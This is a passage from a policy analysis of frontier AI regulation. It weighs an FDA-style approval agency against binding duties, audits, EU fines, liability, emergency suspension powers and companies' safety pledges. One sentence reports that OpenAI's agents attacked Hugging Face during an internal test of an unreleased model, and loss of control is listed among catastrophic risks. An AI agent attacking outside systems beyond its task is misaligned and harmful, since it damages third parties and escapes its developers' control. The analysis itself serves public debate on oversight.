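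Neither decision used the order's voluntary framework, which officials did not finish until August and then declined to publish. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Large developers accepted the framework at a White House meeting, while smaller ones complained that they could not see the rules, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

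Commentators on both left and right call this a licensing system in all but name. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats. The Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours lighter regulation, published a similar complaint in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The paper says that even the administration did not seem to know what a company must do to get permission for a broad release.

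In June the government used a power close to the veto in Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, but it had no published tests. This supports the critics' fear that officials would have too much discretion, though it is weaker evidence against an agency created by statute. Görgen points out that the FDA has to consult the public on its rules and that companies can challenge its decisions in court. Still, the complaints about the FDA's voucher scheme show that a statute doesn't guarantee openness.

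### The critics' case

The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* was the most direct response to Hassett. It builds on *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, in which the policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson criticised proposals for an AI agency in 2023.

The essay's main argument is that officials have an incentive to delay drugs that would save lives. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives in its first year and kill 20 patients. An official who approves it may have to answer for those 20 deaths. Delaying it for a year would lead to a net 980 more deaths, but nobody could identify the patients whom the drug would have saved. The critics call these patients an "invisible graveyard". One of their examples is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. Another is the experimental AIDS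 treatments that more than 1,000 protesters demanded outside the agency's headquarters in 1988.

Critics expect an AI agency to be too cautious for the same reason, and they think its caution could do more harm, because a frontier model might speed up work in every industry. AI can help doctors read scans, scientists find drugs and companies fix vulnerable software. A safety review that ignored the loss of these benefits would be incomplete.

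This argument is strong for drugs whose risks fall mainly on the people who choose to take them. The AIDS protesters wanted to risk their own lives. But a customer who uses a dangerous model to attack a hospital's computers puts other people at risk, and a developer that loses control of its model may do the same. The critics acknowledge that AI has some dangerous uses, but they don't estimate the harm a review might prevent or the benefits it might delay.

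Officials at an AI agency may also face different pressures from those at the FDA. The developers who lose money from a delay are rich, well connected and easy to identify. Three prominent opponents spoke to Trump shortly before he shelved a voluntary order, and OpenAI got its broad launch after 12 days. An AI agency might therefore be too lenient rather than too cautious.

The critics also argue that a general-purpose model has no single use for a regulator to approve. The same problem led AI Now to favour approving applications instead. A regulator could still test whether a model can do something specific, such as break into well-defended networks, which is roughly the purpose of the NSA's classified tests. Such a test might justify blocking a model, but a good result would not prove the model safe for other uses.

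Models also go out of date quickly. The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months that a model often stays in use. The FDA's review, which takes about 12 months, is a fairer comparison, but a review that long could still take up a model's entire useful life. A 90-day review would take up 20–30% of that life and a 30-day review 7–10%, which helps explain why Sacks cared so much about the difference. Approval could work at this speed only if most of the testing happened during training.

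The next objection is that approval favours large companies. Much of the cost of an application is the same for rich and poor applicants. If an approval cost $10 million, Anthropic could have paid for it with about 80 minutes' revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Large companies can also wait longer for an answer and hire lobbyists to shape the rules, which university laboratories and people who publish open models often can't do.

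Some proposals would exempt most small developers by covering only models trained with an enormous amount of computing power, but a start-up trying to join the leaders would still have to pay. Secrecy can favour large companies too. Three of them commented on a draft of the White House framework that smaller rivals couldn't see.

Finally, critics of an approval agency argue that other countries would not wait while American developers sought approval. In May, Trump and Sacks both cited competition with China as a reason for regulatory restraint.

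### Approval as a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it happens, such as a court order against publishing an article or a rule that a film needs a censor's permission. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of later punishment, because the public may never learn what officials suppressed. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

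Chatbots produce text, so the critics think a drug-like approval process "sounds an awful lot like an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech". The White House made a related argument in June, saying in a statement that government oversight of models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted in Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

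Officials could also demand changes to what a new model tells users, because its developer can't earn money from it until they permit its release. The James Madison Institute, a conservative research organisation, warns that this leverage could be used to restrict speech. The Center for American Progress fears that the Trump administration could secretly make political demands of a developer before allowing a release. Since people who disagree about much else share this worry, any approval law should deal with it.

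Courts have considered whether software counts as speech for decades, especially in disputes over encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them.

| Case | What the court decided | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999) | A federal appeals court held that export licences for encryption source code were a prior restraint. It withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. | Export controls on software can raise free-speech problems, but the opinion is not binding. |
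| *Junger v. Daley* (2000) | Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. | Code does not lose protection just because it also makes a machine work. |
| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) | A third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. | The government has more freedom to regulate a program's function than its message. |
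| *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) | The Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned in the United States. It assumed that the First Amendment applied but found that the law addressed national security, not the content of speech. | A law can restrict a major channel for speech if its purpose is unrelated to what people say there. |

The last two cases support the main reply to the critics, that a rule aimed at dangerous capability is not aimed at expression. A test of whether a model can take over a power station's computers gives the same result whatever political views the model expresses. Courts generally uphold a law of this kind if it serves an important purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary.

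Some capabilities are harder to separate from speech. A model that explains how to make a virus more infectious causes harm through words, so a regulator would have to examine the content of its answers. A limit on a model's power to persuade people would be even harder to defend, because persuasion is one of the main purposes of speech.

How officials reach a decision also matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law and held that a censor must act quickly and, to stop a film, must go to court and prove that it is not protected speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court allowed looser procedures for permits that do not depend on the content of speech, as long as officials follow clear standards and courts can review their decisions.

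A narrow approval law that listed specific dangerous capabilities, set a short deadline for decisions and let developers appeal would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. A law that let officials withhold any model until they felt it was "safe" would be much more vulnerable, and so would an unpublished framework if officials used it to block releases.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers or a model's weights are speech. A developer that publishes weights can compare them to the source code in *Junger*, but people can't read ideas in billions of numerical weights as they can in source code. A ban on publishing papers about AI would be a much clearer prior restraint than a rule about releasing a model.

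### Sam Altman's changing position

In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency much like the one these critics oppose. According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), he proposed an American or global body that would license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. He preferred to base the licensing requirement on what a model could do. The law firm Pillsbury gives two of the examples from the hearing, models that could help create new biological agents and models that could persuade or manipulate people. The First Amendment would be a greater obstacle to licensing the second kind.

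Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman testified before a Senate committee again. A senator asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," according to an automatic transcript by Coconote. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that a different party was now in power.

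The question was loaded, since EU law does not require developers to get a regulator's approval before they release a general-purpose model. Altman could also consistently support licences for companies while opposing approval of each model. But at the same hearing, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, he suggested that the industry could work out the right standards for itself, which is hard to reconcile with asking for an agency that could shut a developer down.

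In June 2026, Altman called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" and promised to work with the government to make the models generally available as fast as possible. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", according to the consultancy RANE in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By late 2026 Altman supported slower AI progress and had promised to admit embedded evaluators. This was a partial return to the caution he expressed in 2023, but neither commitment would let a government agency refuse a release.

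Critics suspect that leading companies want licences to keep out competitors. Altman's 2023 proposal fits that suspicion, but his later opposition and Zuckerberg's and Musk's objections to an order that was only voluntary fit it less well. Large companies may well cope with approval better than small ones, but these executives seem to have decided that delay would hurt them more than weaker competition would help them.

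### What the critics would do instead

The critics still see a role for government in dealing with dangerous models. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* supports voluntary testing, technical standards, information-sharing and a quick response to specific threats. It also supports giving people who defend computer networks early access to powerful models, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

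The June order contains much of this programme. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Existing law can deter such people, but it offers less protection against a model that attacks a system without being told to.

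The Commerce Department already had a small office for voluntary testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By early May 2026, CAISI had carried out 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, CAISI had about 30 staff and had received only $30 million since 2024. The institute wanted Congress to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year. Federal News Network also cites a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists for up to $155 million a year, plus set-up costs.

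More money would improve the tests, but a developer could still refuse to take part, or could release a model despite a bad result. A quick response would work only for models that developers host themselves, not for open-weight models. OpenAI's cooperation in June is weak evidence that voluntary testing works, because OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market.

The Joint Commitment is closer to what the critics want, and it has become slightly more concrete. On 3 December the six companies agreed with administration officials to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders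 can use those dates to see whether a company is late, but the announcement mentioned no penalty for lateness.

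## The view that binding duties can work without an approval step

A legislature could also take a middle position and require developers to test their models, publish their safety plans, report accidents, admit auditors and pay for the harm they cause, while letting them decide when to release models without waiting for approval. Supporters hope this would produce much of the knowledge that an approval agency would, without the delay that critics of such an agency fear. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws of this kind, but Congress had not done so by early December 2026.

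A legal duty restrains a race only if the expected fine exceeds what a company gains by breaking the rule, as with the penalty in the two-company game. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's revenue, or about $550 million at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. If the authorities caught half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed $1.1 billion.

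### Published plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

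Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must regularly send that office summaries of the risks from internal deployment. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. At that limit, prosecutors would have to prove more than a thousand violations to reach the $1.1 billion in the example above.

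SB 53 turns a safety framework from a pledge into a duty, because a developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. But the developer still writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

The states' laws require little that the leading companies were not already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that follow industry practice had become law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported. SB 53 is valuable mainly because it stops companies from quietly dropping a practice under pressure and holds newcomers to the same minimum.

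A disclosure duty alone would not stop a developer from publishing an accurate report about a dangerous model and releasing the model the same day. Disclosure works only if somebody acts on it, for example if a customer leaves or a prosecutor sues. Disclosure may do more good among the developers. In an assurance game, compulsory reports would give each company better reason than press releases do to believe that its rivals are holding back.

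Reporting duties also depend on what counts as an incident. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require reports within 15 days, but only about systems offered to others, and only if the incident happened outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have required a report of that attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

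### Independent audits

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent audits. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies this as the main difference from the California and New York laws. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would extend the idea nationally. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

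| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass it to an auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
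| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed verifier, who can see unredacted records at any time |

The yearly auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks in much the same way.

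However, a verifier could not veto a release. According to Trahan's summary, developers must hire one and open their records, but the summary describes no duty to satisfy the verifier before a model goes on sale. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues more broadly that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The FRONTIER Act comes close to such a requirement because it defines "adequate" and makes developers hire someone to check.

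The bill would also let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

Auditors who depend on the companies they inspect may be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence, from an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

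The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this remedy. Auditors and developers would be barred from having a financial stake in each other, and verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if the developer's precautions turned out to be inadequate, unless the verifier had found the fault and recommended a sufficient fix. But the developer would still choose whom to hire, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random would address that problem more directly.

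Two California bills, as proposed in 2025, would also have addressed the quality of auditors. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to complain about them. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence would attract developers to certification, but it would also make lenient certifiers more valuable to them and leave injured people with less protection.

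Independence doesn't help if an auditor has no reliable test to run. The auditors in Gujarat could measure smoke with standard instruments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for a federal law, objects that the plan's audits and risk evaluations rely on methods that don't yet exist. A law that requires these audits and evaluations before the methods are ready could produce reassuring but uninformative reports.

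This problem affects approval at least as much. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warns that technical or institutional limits could make any of them fail or even do harm. Supporters of the middle position can reply that mistakes do less harm under their system. A bad test in an audit produces a misleading report, while an approval agency that used the same test might ban a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

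Binding duties still require someone to write the standards. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is concerned in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* with making AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. His earlier *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that industry and other experts draft codes of conduct under the supervision of a new federal agency, which would enforce them. The agency would approve rules for the whole industry rather than individual models. It could use the companies' expertise without giving them the final decision, but only if it had enough experts of its own to recognize a weak code.

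### Investigations and fines in Europe

The European Union gives its regulator stronger powers than any American state. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also evaluate the model and protect it against theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

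A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. The deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries. A company that signs also sends the Commission a safety report on each new model, but it can start selling the model without waiting for an answer.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Developers of models that were on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

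The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue. After a full year of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, the maximum would be about $2 billion, enough to outweigh the gain in the earlier example. A fine tied to revenue rises as a company grows, whereas California's $1 million fine will matter less each year.

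In June 2026, Anthropic itself proposed penalties based on global revenue, with harsher ones for repeat offenders, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. The European powers are harder to assess in practice because the Commission had held them for only four months by December. They would also come too late for openly released model weights, because nobody can recall them.

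### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability law lets a company choose its own precautions but makes it pay if they fail. An American who sues over a harmful AI system usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Compulsory disclosure can make this easier to prove, because a published safety framework is evidence of what the developer thought reasonable.

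The European Union has made it easier to sue over defective software. A new directive, which applies to products put on sale from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person must prove that the software was defective but not that its maker was careless. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Lau and colleagues reported that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked the US Congress in November for AI liability rules.

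Liability is weakest against disasters that cost more than the company is worth. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, the company's expected loss was $8 billion less than the expected harm to society.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) suggests that courts close this gap with punitive damages. When a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, it would also pay for the larger risk it took. Suppose the same carelessness also brings a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that does $100 million in damage. A court would have to award $80 billion in punitive damages after that accident to make up the missing $8 billion in expected losses. The company could pay this, so it would have reason to spend up to about $10 billion on prevention.

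American courts would probably resist an award of $80 billion for $100 million of damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that the Constitution would seldom allow punitive damages of more than about nine times the actual damage, and this award would be 800 times. The method also assumes that a warning accident comes first.

Compulsory insurance could also help, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents can inspect a developer, demand precautions and charge more if the developer is careless. The model is American nuclear power, where an operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety, unlike developers in a race.

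A fund of that size would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion disaster, and nuclear law also caps what operators owe. Insurers would also struggle to set a fair price, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to estimate the risk from. Insurance and liability are therefore much better suited to hacked companies and faulty products than to the disasters that worry Hinton.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the power to stop a model

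Many supporters of binding duties also want the government to have an emergency power. The draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October 2026 includes both. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered evaluators would examine developers periodically, and developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

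A judge could suspend a model only if the danger was imminent. The thresholds for casualties and damage follow California's law, but the word "imminent" makes the test much stricter. A model that might help someone make a weapon next year may not meet it. The reported terms also don't specify how probable a disaster has to be. A 1% chance of killing 10,000 people means 100 expected deaths, but a judge could reasonably find that the disaster was not imminent.

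The draft is also narrower than what Anthropic proposed in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the June plan covered four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The October draft's reported power to suspend a model covers only the first three. It leaves out the fourth, recursive self-improvement. Amodei said in September that the speed of this process had changed his mind about slowing down. A company spokesperson nevertheless told Bloomberg that the bill represented the June proposals (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*).

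The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a stronger version of this power. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use without first going to a judge. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the danger was imminent. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, and deliberate violations would be crimes. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

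| System | Who can stop a release | Who has to prove the case | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The FDA | The company, that the drug is safe and effective | The drug stays off the market |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, that the model poses a serious risk | The model stays on sale |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary, that a catastrophic risk is imminent | The model stays on sale, and any existing order lapses |
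| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | The Commerce Department, that a catastrophic risk is imminent | The model stays on sale |

Approval and a reserve power differ most when tests are inconclusive, because approval keeps the model off the market while a reserve power leaves it on sale. The choice between them therefore depends on how often tests of frontier models are conclusive, and on whether releasing a dangerous model would do more harm than delaying a safe one.

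Some bills fall between binding duties alone and a strict approval requirement. A House bill introduced in November would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models, but a developer could release its model if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The 1938 drug law similarly let a company sell a new drug if the regulator did not act in time.

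### What Congress has considered

In September, the senators negotiating a power to block unsafe models also discussed a "duty of care", a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof of compliance and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The duty would move some of the burden of proof to developers without holding up every release, and would cover dangers that no list of duties mentions. However, Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and developers might not find out until a court ruled on a case.

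Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections. At about the same time, Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, because existing powers were enough.

After the elections, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs and Beyer are Democrats and Maloy is a Republican, so the basic list of duties has some support in both parties.

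The hardest dispute is over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas. In June the company had asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026). Its draft is consistent with that request only if the draft is rigorous enough.

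Technology companies want one set of rules because conflicting state laws are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. Opponents worry that a federal law would freeze today's standards while the technology advances. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposal that would have blocked state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

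A federal minimum would avoid much of this problem because states could still add stricter rules, but companies would lose the single standard they want. Jacobs and her colleagues chose this approach. In November, Trahan also proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

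## Whether companies have kept safety pledges that cost them something

A pledge restrains a race only if a company keeps it even when it would gain by breaking it. In the two-company game, the company would have to turn down the extra 3 it could earn by racing while its rival held back. Publishing a safety report is weak evidence that a company would do this, since reports cost little and can attract customers. Giving up revenue or letting a rival overtake it in order to keep a pledge is much stronger evidence.

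The reason for holding back also matters. A developer may delay a model because it promised to, because an earlier model has just attacked somebody, because officials are watching, or because customers would not want a faulty product. If the promise caused the delay, similar promises may hold in future, but restraint prompted by an attack may fade once people stop talking about it.

### Scores for the promises of 2023 and 2024

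In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

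Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments. A company scored a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

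The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did best where compliance also helped them sell their products. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, which they did by giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Protecting model weights well is expensive, and customers rarely see it. Eleven companies scored zero in this area, and the average was 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.

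A company can score low without having broken its word, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail may help thieves. Some high scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made neither still got the points. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 84%.

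The scores do not measure how much a company spent or gave up to comply, or what it would have done without the pledge. Both matter for judging a pledge, but Wang and colleagues say the second cannot be determined from public information.

The promises that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 could require far greater sacrifices. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable, and not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. A company that kept this last promise might have to give up its lead over competitors.

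Twelve companies went on to publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%.

These scores measure what companies promised, not whether they kept those promises. Stelling and colleagues found that the wording was often too vague to determine whether a company had complied. This is a serious weakness, because rivals and customers can't punish a breach they can't identify. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a partial remedy. The company, or a firm it hires, translates each commitment into specific controls, which an outside reviewer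 then checks. If the reviewer has only the framework's text, the findings depend heavily on how the reviewer interprets it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more than promises. A panel of experts gave nine companies letter grades from A to F. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The best grade for information-sharing was a B+. The best grade for "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling AI that may exceed human abilities, was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F in that category.

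The institute campaigns on AI risk and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it is not a neutral judge. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model works in practice.

The index's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This bears more directly on the race than any of the grades, because a pause was the biggest sacrifice these companies had promised. OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained their changes in detail.

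### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds for each. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A "Critical" model would create an unprecedented danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

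A section called "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim.

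OpenAI reasons that a careless rival would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so strict safeguards on its own models would achieve less. It says it would stay more careful than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

In a repeated game, a company can make its rival behave better by threatening to drop its own restraint if the rival does. OpenAI's clause works a little like that threat, but it also makes OpenAI's standards depend on the least careful developer, whose safeguards may be so weak that stronger ones are still poor.

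The test of overall risk also gets easier to pass as the world gets more dangerous. Suppose one careless release creates a 5% yearly chance of a disaster, and each later release with relaxed safeguards adds half a percentage point. Every company could argue that its own half point was not a meaningful increase, yet ten such releases would double the risk. OpenAI itself would judge whether the increase was meaningful, though it has to announce publicly that it is using the exception.

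The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. In 2023, Altman had given persuasion as an example of an ability that might need a licence. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also said that much of the problem needed a response from society as a whole. OpenAI kept other rules against political manipulation.

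### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In a February post, Anthropic (2026) says it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to meet the policy's third level of safeguards, which it activated in May 2025. It adds that the cost was reasonable, so this was a mild test. Also in May 2025, Anthropic made the third level easier to reach by no longer requiring security that could stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that insider theft added little to the dangers in question.

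On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the industry unilaterally.

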